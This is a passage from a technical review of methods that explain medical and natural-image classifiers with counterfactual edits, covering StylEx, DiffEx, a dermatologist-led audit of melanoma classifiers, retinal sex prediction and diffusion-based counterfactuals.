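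Lang and colleagues report cases where the animations showed a subtle change that specialists could neither clearly describe nor explain. Such a change may still matter to the classifier, but without a description, nobody can look for it in other patients or edit it by another method.

### What a coordinate may hide

Lang and colleagues state that their method "was not designed to assess causality", but *Explaining in Style* notes that the average change in the score can be viewed as an estimate of an average causal effect. These statements are compatible because they concern different causal relationships. Shifting a coordinate is an experiment on the classifier, so it can show that the edit changes the score, but not that high blood sugar makes eyelids pale or that low haemoglobin is related to eyeliner. In a summary for Google Research, Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) likewise describe the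 attributes as something to interpret and research further.

The experiment shows how changing the coordinate affects the classifier, which may differ from the effect of the property that people name. A coordinate could thicken the eyeliner and slightly smooth the skin, and viewers would credit the eyeliner even if the smoother skin changed the score. The user studies can't rule this out, because participants only had to name the most prominent change. They could all answer "glasses" even if the eyebrows also changed, as they sometimes did in Chen's edits.

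StylEx has no labels for the properties it should separate. *DISSECT* (2021), a related method that produces several different counterfactuals for an image, describes separating properties without labels as particularly challenging. It adds a network that encourages the changes to be distinct, but each change can still involve more than one property.

Training with the classifier may also lead the generator to preserve the score through details people can't see, because the classifier loss doesn't depend on whether a detail is visible. CycleGAN hid the details of aerial photographs in faint patterns, and a StylEx generator could in principle do something similar. A coordinate might then combine a visible change with an adversarial one. JPEG-compressing the edited images before scoring them would be an easy check, since compression disrupted CycleGAN's hidden patterns.

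Like Detect, StylEx can find only signals that its generator can draw. Training the generator with the classifier helps it draw small signs of disease, but StyleGAN works best on images with a standard layout. Lang and colleagues expect it to struggle with ordinary photographs of skin, where background, angle and lighting vary a lot.

The consistency filter can also discard real signals. It exists because a large shift can produce an unrealistic image, which may push the score the same way whichever direction the coordinate moves. But pneumonia makes parts of the lungs whiter on an X-ray and emphysema makes them darker, so a shift in either direction from a normal X-ray could correctly raise the score for abnormality. AttFind would discard that coordinate. It also overlooks signals whose positive and negative effects cancel out on average, and the medical study's filter removes coordinates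 whose direction differs between the two classes. All of these rules favour signals that have the same effect everywhere.

### Embryos, then pets and faces

The DISCOVER method also trains a generator to separate the properties that drive a classifier. In *Visual interpretability of image-based classification models by generative latent space disentanglement*, Rotem, Schwartz and colleagues (2024) applied it to embryos from in vitro fertilisation, and specialists could interpret the properties both across the dataset and for single embryos.

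DISCOVER did not find the inner cell mass, the group of cells that develops into the fetus, although the classifier's training labels were explicitly based in part on it. Other properties together may have carried the same information, the classifier may have barely used the inner cell mass, or the generator may have been unable to isolate it. The method's output alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

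*DISentangled Counterfactual Visual interpretER (DISCOVER) generalizes to natural images* (2024) extends DISCOVER to pets and human faces. For dogs and cats, the attributes it found were nose size, the muzzle area and face size. For human faces, they were the cheeks and jawline, the eyebrows and hair, and the eyes. The pet attributes differ from StylEx's mouths, eyes and ears. Both lists could be right, because the two methods explained different classifiers, but the lists could also differ because each generator divides an animal's face into properties in its own way. Running both methods on the same classifier would help show which explanation is right.

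### Listing the attributes first

StylEx finds an attribute first, and people then name it. DiffEx, which Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2025) presented in *Explaining in Diffusion*, starts with named attributes. A vision-language model generates a list of them from a few example images, arranged in levels such as beak, beak colour and yellow. A diffusion model then edits each attribute into a set of images, following a text instruction, and the classifier scores the results. DiffEx needs no new training, whereas each StyleGAN2 in the medical study took eight days to train on four specialised chips.

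Testing every combination would take too long, so DiffEx keeps only the most influential properties at the top level and then tests their subtypes. It keeps a subtype only if it has more influence than its parent. For perceived age, the search moves from beards to particular styles, and a Balbo beard shifted the classifier's output further toward "older" than a full beard did. However, if the general instruction "beard" has little effect, the search never reaches a style that might have had a large one.

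The published paper defines the influence of a property s as the change in the average score:

I(s) = |(1/N) Σ C(g(xᵢ, s)) − (1/N) Σ C(xᵢ)|

Here g(xᵢ, s) is image xᵢ after the edit, and C is the logit for the class in question. Kazimi and colleagues' 2024 preprint instead averages the size of each image's change:

I(s) = (1/N) Σ |C(g(xᵢ, s)) − C(xᵢ)|

The earlier example edit, which adds 4 to half the scores and subtracts 4 from the rest, has an influence of 0 under the published formula and 4 under the preprint's. The preprint's formula can therefore detect signals whose meaning depends on context. However, it also gives a positive influence to an edit that only changes the score at random, so it needs a comparison with placebo edits.

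Using DiffEx, Kazimi and colleagues found that adding a collar raised the score for "dog". They suggest that more dogs than cats wore collars in the training photographs, which would make the collar a shortcut. Counting the collars in those photographs would test this. DiffEx also works on whole scenes, which are difficult for a generator that specialises in faces or single objects. Adding a tractor or a dirt road raised a classifier's score for rural places, and removing caviar from a meal raised the score for fast food.

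The DiffEx paper says that DiffEx covers a much broader range of attributes than StylEx. It lists ten for each of six tasks, compared with three to eight for StylEx. But the StylEx lists contain only the attributes mentioned in *Explaining in Style*, which showed just the top few for each classifier. The two methods also explained different classifiers. A longer list is better only if the classifier uses the additional attributes.

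In a user study with birds, participants identified the correct property 88% of the time from DiffEx's pictures, 77% from StylEx's and 53% from Grad-CAM heatmaps. Participants rated DiffEx lower for changing one property without affecting others than for overall edit quality (3.16 against 3.39 for birds and 3.20 against 3.66 for faces), so off-target changes remain a concern.

A property named in advance may cover several visible signals. DiffEx's list for retinal photographs includes "glaucoma", a disease with several visible signs. If adding glaucoma to an image changes the score, the classifier could be responding to any of those signs, or to whatever else the diffusion model associates with the word. Such a list may also omit signals that nobody expects. StylEx could find the pale eyelid margin without anyone suggesting it, but DiffEx would test it only if the language model had listed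 it.

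## Skin-cancer classifiers: dermatologists describe pairs of counterfactual images

In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) asked two dermatologists to describe in their own words how pairs of edited skin images differed, rather than starting from a list of attributes as DiffEx does. Three of the authors had also carried out the study of COVID-19 X-rays. DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), describes the experiments more fully.

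The team studied five classifiers meant to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless growths that look like it, such as moles.

| Classifier | Origin | Training images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepDerm | Reproduction of a well-known academic classifier | Clinical and dermoscopic |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic, with a later version approved in Europe | Clinical |
| Scanoma | Smartphone app | Unknown |
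| Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) | Smartphone app | Unknown |
| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller version of a competition winner | Dermoscopic |

Clinical images are ordinary photographs. Dermoscopic images come from a device that magnifies the skin and shows its deeper layers. The team used 889 clinical and 20,260 dermoscopic images and tested every classifier on both kinds, even if it had been trained on only one. All five classifiers performed poorly on another 282 clinical images that none of them could have seen in training.

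The team first tried three kinds of saliency map, but learned little except that the classifiers may focus on the lesion.

### Requesting a score

The edits came from a modified version of the method in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2019). The user gives the generator an image and the score that the classifier should assign to the edited version. As the requested score rises, the relevant properties become stronger in the edited images. When Singla's team used the method on a chest X-ray classifier and requested higher scores for an enlarged heart, the heart in the edited X-rays grew, as it should.

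The edited image has to look real, get the requested score, and contain enough of the original for the generator to restore it. In DeGrave's version, the generator G minimises

Loss = L_GAN + 3 L_rec + L_f

L_GAN is the usual adversarial loss. L_f measures how far the classifier's output is from the requested one. The team divided the outputs into ten ranges, from 0–0.1 to 0.9–1, and aimed for the middle of the chosen range. L_rec compares two reconstructions with the original image x, pixel by pixel:

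L_rec = ‖x − G(x, c₀)‖₁ + ‖x − G(G(x, c), c₀)‖₁

Here c₀ is the range that contains the original score, and c is the requested range. The first term penalises changes when the user requests the score that the image already has. The second term is CycleGAN's cycle consistency.

Singla's team had given L_rec a weight of 100. DeGrave's team lowered it step by step until people could see the differences between edited images, and settled on 3. They also switched to a generator design similar to CycleGAN's, which reproduced fine details such as hair.

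### A red dot in the corner

DeGrave's team's most important modification was to make the discriminator compare edited images with real images of any score. In the original method, the discriminator compares an edited image with real images that have the requested score. This encourages the generator to copy anything common among those images, whether or not the classifier uses it. The same problem arose with signals a and b, where an editor changes b because b usually accompanies a.

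To test this change, they put a red dot in the corner of every melanoma image used to train the generators. They had trained the melanoma classifier on images without added marks, so it was unlikely to depend on the dot. The generator trained with the original discriminator altered the dot when the requested score changed, but the one trained with the new discriminator did not.

DeGrave argues that, because of this modification, every attribute that differs within a pair affects the classifier. The test supports this for a dot in the corner, which is separate from the lesion. A darker lesion and a bluish-white veil over it are harder to separate. If most real images have both or neither, even the new discriminator may classify an image with only one as fake, so the generator may still change them together.

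### From pairs to a global account

The team trained ten generators, one for each combination of classifier and image type. Training each one took between a week and a month on a single graphics processor. The generators made two versions of each original image, a "benign" one with a requested score of 0.05 and a "malignant" one with a requested score of 0.95.

The dermatologists compared these two versions with each other, not with the original, so artefacts that the generator adds equally to both, such as a slight blur, don't count as differences. Artefacts that depend on the requested score still can. Blurriness was among the ten most common differences in SSCD's dermoscopic pairs, either because SSCD responds to blur or because its generator blurred one version more than the other.

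The procedure had five steps:

1. Discard a pair if the classifier did not put its two versions on opposite sides of the threshold between benign and malignant.
2. Discard a pair if either dermatologist saw artefacts in it. To allow fair comparisons, keep an original image only if its pairs passed for all five classifiers.
3. Shuffle the pairs from all the classifiers, and randomly place the malignant version on the left or right. The dermatologists didn't know which version was which.
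4. Ask each dermatologist which version looks more like melanoma, which attributes differ, and in which direction.
5. After the first 100 pairs, group similar descriptions into a list. "Skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines" became one attribute. For the remaining pairs, the dermatologists could choose from the list or write something new.

The team kept 92 clinical and 100 dermoscopic originals, which makes 960 pairs across the five classifiers. Twenty pairs take about 30 minutes, so the full set is roughly 24 hours of work for each dermatologist. The team later dropped 4% of the images because of artefacts.

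For each classifier and image type, the team calculated how often, on average, the two dermatologists noted each attribute in the malignant version of a pair and in the benign version. The team assigned an attribute to one version if it was more than twice as common there as in the other. Suppose that in 100 pairs, one dermatologist notes a darker lesion in the malignant version 70 times and the other does so 50 times, an average of 60%. If they note a darker lesion in the benign version 10 and 6 times, an average of 8%, the team would assign that attribute to the malignant version.

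### Lesions and the skin around them

Darker pigmentation of the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier and both image types. The dermatologists noted it in most pairs.

| Attribute | Version in which it was more common |
| --- | --- |
| Darker lesion | Malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually malignant |
| Darker surrounding skin, clinical images | Malignant, most often for SIIM-ISIC |
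| Pinker surrounding skin, dermoscopic images | Benign for DeepDerm, malignant for Scanoma |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes malignant in clinical ones |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier |

Dermatologists also look for dark pigment and multiple colours in a lesion. The malignant dermoscopic images for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD had irregular pigment networks, another sign dermatologists use. The classifiers differed more in how they responded to the surrounding skin.

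Not every attribute of the surrounding skin is a shortcut. Brown spots can be a sign of sun damage, and DeGrave cites a study that found sun damage more often around melanomas than around benign moles. Brown spots may therefore be related to melanoma, but a classifier that gives a lower melanoma score when they are present uses them in the wrong direction. Hair may indicate where on the body the lesion is.

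The dermatologists usually agreed with the classifiers about which version looked more like melanoma. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, where they agreed less often than chance, possibly because ModelDerm was trained only on clinical images. The dermatologists agreed most with Scanoma, even though other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma.

Pairs can also help explain individual mistakes. In one dermoscopic image, Scanoma classified a benign lesion as malignant partly because of its dark, irregular pigment. The dermatologists on the team would themselves have biopsied it. In another image, ModelDerm missed a melanoma, and the counterfactual it classified as malignant had a lighter lesion, redder skin and less hair. Each finding applies only to that image, and the pairs alone don't show which of the three changes affected ModelDerm's score.

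### Why a count does not measure an effect

The share of pairs in which an attribute differs depends not only on the classifier but also on whether the attribute is relevant to the image, whether the generator can change it, and whether the dermatologist notices the change. A barely visible change can have a large effect on the score, as DeGrave, Cai and colleagues point out in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, the May 2023 preprint of the study.

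Suppose a generator can remove hair but not add it, and 10 of 100 images show hair. Removing the hair raises the melanoma logit by 3. Darkening the lesion raises the logit by 1 in all 100 images. The dermatologists could note darker lesions in 100% of pairs and a change in hair in at most 10%, although removing hair has three times the effect of darkening the lesion in the images that show hair.

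The two dermatologists usually agreed on whether an attribute mattered and in which direction, but not on how often it differed. The counts are therefore better for finding candidate signals than for ranking them. They also can't show whether two signals have a greater effect together than separately.

### Shifting the colour of 20,260 images

The team tested one attribute, pinker skin, directly. The pinker colour often extended across the whole image, which suggested that the classifiers were responding to lighting or the camera's colour balance. Unlike most attributes, colour balance can be changed with a simple formula.

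They converted all 20,260 dermoscopic images to CIELUV, a system that describes each pixel by its lightness, L\*, and two colour coordinates, u\* and v\*. They shifted the colour coordinates of every pixel by the same small amount, converted the image back and recorded the change in the classifier's output. They repeated this with shifts of equal size towards different hues.

Shifting the images' colour changed the classifiers' scores in the same directions as in the pairs. Making images pinker lowered DeepDerm's melanoma score and raised Scanoma's. The largest average change across all classifiers and hues was a drop of 0.17 for DeepDerm, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two other ways of shifting colour led to similar conclusions.

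This is strong evidence that the classifiers use colour balance. The finding is global, the edit involves no generator, and the shifts towards other hues work much like placebo edits. But the edit changes the colour of the lesion as well as the skin around it, so the test doesn't show that pinker skin alone would have the same effect. The test also illustrates why counts are a poor measure of effect. Pinkness was most common in SIIM-ISIC's pairs, at 42%, but DeepDerm responded most to a colour shift.

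The dermatologists named more than 40 attributes in the dermoscopic images alone, and most have no such formula. Blurriness would be an exception, since software can blur an image by a chosen amount. But no available tool could reliably add an irregular pigment network without changing anything else. Swapping the markers on X-rays was easier because each marker fits into a small patch.

Researchers can test some signals by changing them on the patient. DeGrave describes a study that compared a commercial classifier's outputs before and after someone drew surgical markings on the skin. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) report in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* that the markings reduced the share of benign lesions the classifier identified correctly from 84.1% to 45.8%. Photographing lesions before and after shaving the surrounding skin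 would test the effect of hair in the same way.

### Skin tone or lighting

Darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference in the clinical pairs, and it consistently appeared in the malignant versions. In some pairs, only a shadow or the edge of the lesion was darker, which made the lesion look larger. In others, all the visible skin was darker, which could represent a darker skin tone, weaker light or a different camera setting.

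The distinction between skin tone and lighting matters because earlier research found that such classifiers perform worse on dark skin. If skin tone itself raises the score, a classifier may call more harmless lesions malignant in people with dark skin. Lighting alone may also affect these patients, because camera makers often tune exposure and colour for light skin.

In their preprint, DeGrave and colleagues described the method as uncovering a bias related to skin tone. DeGrave later said, more cautiously, that the explanation remains unclear. The later reading is better because the generator can change skin tone and lighting together in one edit.

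The team tried to separate the two by changing the brightness of the clinical images in three ways, but the conclusions depended on the method. One reason may be that the methods change contrast differently. Multiplying every pixel's brightness by the same number changes light skin more than a dark mole, while adding a constant to L\* shifts both equally, so neither method changes only the skin.

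Researchers could measure the effect of lighting by photographing the same lesions at several exposures. They can't vary a patient's skin tone this way, so testing its effect would require either a more precise image editor or a comparison of patients who are similar in other respects.

### What screening and descriptions leave out

Screening made the pairs easier to compare, but it also affected which signals the audit could find. Only 92 of the 889 clinical photographs passed for all five classifiers. DeGrave notes that generators like these may have difficulty changing the size of a lesion. If a classifier depends heavily on size, the generator might fail to move the score across the threshold, and the team would discard the pair that came closest to revealing the signal. Rejecting artefacts has a similar drawback, because an artefact that changes a classifier's answer may be a clue to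 a real weakness.

The dermatologists could also report only changes they could see and describe, so they could not have reported a faint adversarial change hidden beneath a visible one. Their training may have influenced what they reported, since a specialist in dermoscopy might look mainly for textbook signs. Letting them write freely reduced this problem, but someone still had to decide which descriptions meant the same thing.

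Singla and colleagues found that people can miss even a property as familiar as gender. They trained a smile classifier on photographs in which everyone who smiled was a man, then showed people edits made for this classifier and asked whether "smile" or "smile and gender" was changing. People chose "smile and gender" only 12.5% of the time, partly because most of the edits left gender unchanged. According to a separate gender classifier, edits towards smiling changed the person's gender in 12% of images, and edits away from smiling in 35%. For a classifier trained on balanced data, the figures were 7% and 8%.

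### Control classifiers

The dermatology audit did not compare the classifiers it studied with ones that had learned nothing about melanoma. Generators might darken lesions for almost any classifier because darkening is an easy way to change an image of skin. ModelDerm's reversed response to dermoscopic images is evidence against this simple explanation, but it does not show how strong a response to expect by chance.

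Rahman and colleagues made this comparison in November 2026 with a different kind of audit. Their diffusion model generates small dermoscopic images and has a control for each of seven signs from a melanoma checklist. They raised one control from 0 to 1, kept the others fixed, and recorded the change in the classifier's logit.

To check the method, they trained classifiers to detect one of the signs instead of melanoma, so that they knew which control should have the largest effect. The first check, with a classifier trained to detect a blue-white veil, failed. Veils were so rare that the training groups differed more in blood vessels and pigment networks than in veils, so the classifier responded more to other controls. They then matched the training images on the other signs and trained 16 new classifiers, each to detect one of four signs. The expected control had the largest effect for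 all 16, while TCAV identified the right sign for 11.

They also trained 18 classifiers on randomly shuffled melanoma labels, and 11 of them responded more to pigmentation than to any of the other three signs. So if a classifier responds most to pigmentation, that is weak evidence that it has learned to use pigmentation to detect melanoma.

The size of the response was more informative. To compare classifiers, Rahman's team divided each effect by the standard deviation of the classifier's logits on real images. Raising the pigmentation control had an average effect of 1.01 in six melanoma classifiers and 0.23 in classifiers trained on shuffled labels. In a larger set of melanoma classifiers, raising the control increased the logit in all 15 trained on one dataset and all 6 trained on another. This supports the finding of DeGrave's team that melanoma classifiers respond to pigmentation, although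 Rahman's team used different classifiers and a different generator.

The pigmentation control also made off-target changes. According to a separate model that measured the seven signs, blue-white veil increased by 7.2 standard deviations, compared with 3.2 for pigmentation. Rahman's team estimated that the veil accounted for only 3% to 18% of the total effect on the melanoma score, while overall colour contributed about as much as pigmentation. But the measured changes explained only 10% to 29% of the variation in the score, so the classifiers may have responded to something else in the images. No dermatologist described these images, though a description might have helped to identify it.

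## Sex from retinal photographs: testing a candidate signal in new patients

Dermatologists already knew many of the signs that melanoma classifiers responded to, but eye doctors had no list of signs for sex, because nobody knew that a retinal photograph shows whether the patient is a man or a woman. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017; journal version 2018). In new patients, the networks predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.97, both in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and in EyePACS, an American eye-screening service.

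Other teams have since obtained similar results. In *Effects of Hypertension, Diabetes, and Smoking on Age and Sex Prediction*, Kim, Noh and colleagues (2020) reached more than 0.96 at a hospital in South Korea. They gave every photograph the same average and spread of red, green and blue, so their network could not have depended on overall colour or brightness. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) reached only 0.80 in a mixed group of clinic patients.

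### Where the networks look

Poplin's team made 100 attention maps for each task and asked three ophthalmologists which structures they highlighted, without telling them what the task was. For sex, the maps highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, in 78% of cases and the blood vessels in 71%. For age, they highlighted the disc in 33% and the vessels in 95%. The maps came from separate, smaller networks, so they are only indirect evidence about the accurate network. The main vessels also pass through the disc, so a highlighted disc could mean that its size, its colour or the angle of the vessels mattered.

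Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, suggested the fovea, the small pit responsible for sharp central vision, as a source of the signal. Their network was 85.4% accurate in patients without disease at the fovea and 69.4% in patients with it, but the diseased eyes may have differed in other ways. The network was also 77.0% accurate on 714 photographs that specialists had rejected because the main structures were not visible enough.

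In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) covered parts of 120 photographs with grey squares. Covering the area around the disc had a strong effect in 80% of the photographs. The researchers then looked through hundreds of photographs and noticed that men and women differed in the angle between the vessels near the disc.

Dieck's team also tested whether the network relies on a faint mosaic in the retina, which might arise because most women have two X chromosomes, one of which is inactive in each cell. People with Turner syndrome are female but have only one X chromosome, so they should lack the mosaic. The network still classified 33 of the 36 tested as female, so it probably doesn't depend much on such a mosaic, although Turner syndrome could affect the retina in other ways too.

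### Measured differences and an edited one

In 2020, Yamashita and colleagues measured known anatomical features in 111 photographs, including the shape of the disc, the angles of the vessels and the colour of the retina around the disc. Together, the features separated men from women with a score of 77.9%, which some later papers call accuracy and others call AUROC. Similar measurements later identified sex in 80.4% of cases, according to *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*. The features came from anatomy rather than from a network, so they can't show what a network uses.

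StylEx starts from the network and edits one attribute of an image at a time. When Lang and colleagues made the vessels of the choroid, the layer behind the retina, more visible, the score for "male" rose, though earlier research had suggested the opposite. Their panel suspected that the result came from something particular to the UK Biobank photographs, such as how short-sightedness or pigmentation was distributed among the men and women.

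Eye length is a plausible link, since short-sighted eyes tend to be long. In the population of Kumejima, a Japanese island, both men and women whose measured features were more "masculine" tended to have longer eyes. Comparing men and women with equally long and equally pigmented eyes would show whether their choroids still differ.

Retinal thickness is a more recent candidate. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* reports that the macula, the central area around the fovea, is thinner in women even after adjustment for eye length. Munk's team also predicted sex better from three-dimensional scans, which show thickness directly, than from photographs (0.90 against 0.80). Neither study tested whether thickness affects photographs in a way that a network could use.

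### From a network to fourteen hypotheses

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, a 2023 paper in *PNAS Nexus*, used a network to suggest differences and then looked for them in new patients. They worked in four stages:

1. Train a network to predict sex and check it, using 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes.
2. Study visualisations of the network and write down hypotheses about how men's and women's eyes differ.
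3. Test every hypothesis on 100 new photographs.
4. Retest those that pass on another 400 photographs, with a correction for the number of tests.

The team left out diseased eyes so that the network could not infer sex from diseases that are more common in one sex. Its AUROC was 0.66 on test photographs from a public collection and 0.73 on those from a Vancouver hospital. Both scores are far below Poplin's 0.97, probably because this network learned from about 3,300 photographs instead of 1.8 million. Its candidate signals may therefore not be the ones that make the best networks so accurate.

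Delavari's team made saliency maps, which highlighted the disc, the vessels and sometimes the fovea. They also used activation maximisation, which changed the pixels of a photograph step by step to raise the network's output for "male" or "female". The "male" versions gained thick, tube-like structures and a sharper disc, while the disc faded in the "female" versions.

Neither technique is clustering or counterfactual generation. Activation maximisation resembles counterfactual generation, but it has no generator to keep the image realistic and does not constrain the image to stay near the original.

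The team drew two themes from these pictures: men have more prominent vessels and a more prominent disc. They turned these into 14 measurable hypotheses, ten about the vessels and four about the disc and its surroundings. A typical one was that men's vessels have more branches.

The last two stages would work just as well for a signal found by clustering or counterfactual images, because they require only a measurable property and a prediction about which group has more of it. For StylEx's choroidal vessels, one possible measure is the tessellation index, which *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* defines as red / (red + green + blue) for a patch of the photograph. The index rises as more of the choroid shows through.

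### Why the test needs new patients

A result is usually called significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. The more features a study tests, the more likely it is to find at least one false positive. If none of 14 features differed between men and women, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. For 40 features, it would be 87%. Delavari's team raised this objection to Yamashita's study, which tested about 40 features on one dataset without correcting for the number of tests.

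In the final stage, they used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its rank. With nine tests, a third-smallest p-value of 0.01 becomes 0.01 × 9/3 = 0.03.

No such formula can correct for the second stage, because nobody can count how many properties a person considers while looking through visualisations. Suppose the men in the training photographs happen to have larger discs than the women. The network may learn this, the visualisations may show it, and a test on the same photographs would confirm it. The same chance difference is unlikely to appear in new patients.

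Each effect size below is the difference between men and women divided by the standard deviation. A negative number means the difference was in the opposite direction from the one hypothesized.

| Hypothesis about men's eyes | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs | Confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| More branching points | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
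| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Larger optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| More vessel coverage, upper quadrant near the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| More vessel coverage, whole retina | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |
| Smaller vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | −0.02 | No |
| More vessel coverage, lower quadrant near the temple | 0.51 | −0.05 | No |
| Darker area around the disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |

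Every effect shrank. In a small sample, only large differences reach significance, so those that pass tend to be ones that chance has exaggerated. Without the second test, the team would have reported nine differences, some of them several times too large. (Their own table for the first 100 photographs has ten p-values below 0.05. The paper's text and tables disagree about which one they did not retest.)

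The evidence for the five confirmed features is modest. The reported p-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. That is defensible because the team had predicted the directions, but two-sided tests would double the p-values, and only the branches, the branching points and the darker area would stay below 0.05. Three of the five features also describe much the same thing, because a vessel network with more branching points usually has more branches and a greater total length.

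The new photographs also came from the same Vancouver hospital as a third of the photographs used to develop the network. Testing on new patients helps rule out chance patterns in the original sample, but not patterns that persist among that hospital's patients. The men and women were of similar age, but the data did not include ethnicity.

### Teaching people to see the difference

Delavari's team then tested whether people could learn to see the differences. Participants looked at pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and tried to pick the man's. They judged 100 pairs, trained for about 15 minutes, and then judged another 100. The training included a short presentation on the new features and 50 practice pairs with feedback.

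| Group | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs | 52.0% | 66.2% |

The team reported a large effect size for the ophthalmologists, d = 2.63. This is the gain of 14 percentage points divided by the spread of scores between participants, which was only about 5 points. The training helped nearly all of them by a similar amount, but they still chose wrongly in a third of the pairs.

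It is unclear how much of the gain came from the five features. With an effect size of 0.30, a randomly chosen man has more branching points than a randomly chosen woman about 58% of the time. Even if all five features were independent and normally distributed, someone who measured them perfectly and combined them ideally would be right about 65% of the time. The participants did slightly better by eye, so they may have learned other cues from the feedback, or the differences in the test pairs may have been larger than average. A comparison group that practised with feedback but never saw the presentation would help separate these explanations.

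Dieck's team had less success with an online quiz that taught people to look at the angles between vessels. The quiz also included 50 practice photographs with feedback, but participants averaged 54%. They judged one photograph at a time, which is harder than choosing between two.

### Sex differences in diabetic retinopathy

In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) applied the first two stages to diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retina's small vessels. They selected 2,967 photographs so that the men and women were similar in age, ethnicity, blood sugar and disease severity. Two networks predicted sex with AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.75. The saliency maps highlighted the macula in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men.

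The team hypothesized that women with the disease may be at higher risk of swelling in the macula, and men at higher risk of the advanced form, in which new vessels grow. The maps support this only weakly. The 2023 paper cites a study by Ilanchezian and colleagues in which a general sex classifier relied mostly on the disc for evidence of "male" and on the macula for evidence of "female", so the pattern may have little to do with diabetes.

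The dataset is also poorly suited to testing the hypothesis, because matching men and women for severity removes much of the difference in advanced disease that the hypothesis predicts. To test it, researchers would need to follow unselected patients and count how many men and women develop each complication.

### What an editing test would require

The five features confirmed in 2023 differ between men and women, at least in the Vancouver patients. Nobody edited these features in the images to see whether the network's output changes, so the study does not show that the network uses them. *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), a news story about the research from Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute, therefore overstates the findings in its title.

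Activation maximisation gives a hint that the network uses vessels, because adding vessel-like tubes raised the "male" output. But it also changed many other pixels, and the tubes it added were thick, whereas the team confirmed more branches and greater vessel length. The share of the whole retina covered by vessels hardly differed. The network could also use disc size even though the team did not confirm a larger disc, because it could have learned an accidental difference from its training photographs.

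The darker area around the disc would be the easiest feature to test because the team's software already marks a ring there to measure its brightness. Researchers could lighten the ring in men's photographs, darken it in women's, and record the change in the logit. The average difference in brightness between the sexes was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the edits should include changes that small. The same change to a ring elsewhere on the retina would serve as a placebo edit.

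Testing the choroid as a signal would require changing the background without changing the retinal vessels. *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* (2026) describes such an edit for a different classifier. Altering colour, contrast and brightness outside the vessels and optic disc substantially reduced that classifier's accuracy from 80.6%.

Vessels are harder to edit because removing a branch leaves a gap that has to be filled. Kim and colleagues in South Korea erased vessels by extending the surrounding background over them, but then trained new networks on the edited photographs. This tests whether the rest of the photograph contains enough information to predict sex. To test whether the original network uses the vessels, someone would have to run it on the edited photographs.

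Su, Meidinger and colleagues (2026) did this for diabetic retinopathy in *A General Bézier Tree Encoding Counterfactual Framework for Retinal-Vessel-Mediated Disease Analysis*. They described each retina's vessels as 200 to 500 curves, changed one property of the curves, and used a diffusion model to generate a matching photograph. In 500 healthy retinas, making the vessels much more winding raised a classifier's average predicted probability of disease by 0.43. Deleting random pixels from the vessel map, as a control, had less than a tenth of that effect.

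The control does not bend any vessels, so the classifier might still have been reacting to unnatural curves. The diffusion model could also have added other signs of disease when it produced the new photograph.

Another of their edits deletes 10%, 20% or 30% of the vessel segments. This comes close to testing Delavari's vessel features, since it reduces both the number of branches and their total length. But in the 400 photographs, women had only about 5% fewer branches than men and 2% less total length. If the "male" score fell only after a 30% deletion, the network would be sensitive to missing vessels, but that would do little to explain how it distinguishes real men from real women.

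## Faces and everyday objects: counterfactual images from diffusion models

Su's team chose what to change in the retinal photographs and used the diffusion model only to generate the matching picture. Most diffusion methods for faces and everyday objects instead use the classifier to guide the change. The user names a target class, such as "smiling" or "zebra". The classifier's gradient pushes the picture towards that class, and the diffusion model keeps the picture realistic. Both affect the result, so a viewer can't easily tell which changes came from the classifier.

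### Steering a diffusion model

A diffusion model trains on pictures with a known amount of added noise. At noise level t, the noisy picture is

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where x is the original, ε is random noise, and ᾱₜ falls from about 1 at the lowest noise level to about 0 at the highest. To edit an existing picture, the model starts partway instead of from pure noise, so that the layout survives but the details can change.

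Two methods from 2022 established this approach. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie introduced DiME, and Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DVCE. Both follow these steps:

1. Add noise to the original up to an intermediate level. With 200 levels in total, DiME starts at level 60 and DVCE at level 100.
2. Estimate the clean picture, x̂ₜ, that corresponds to the current noisy one.
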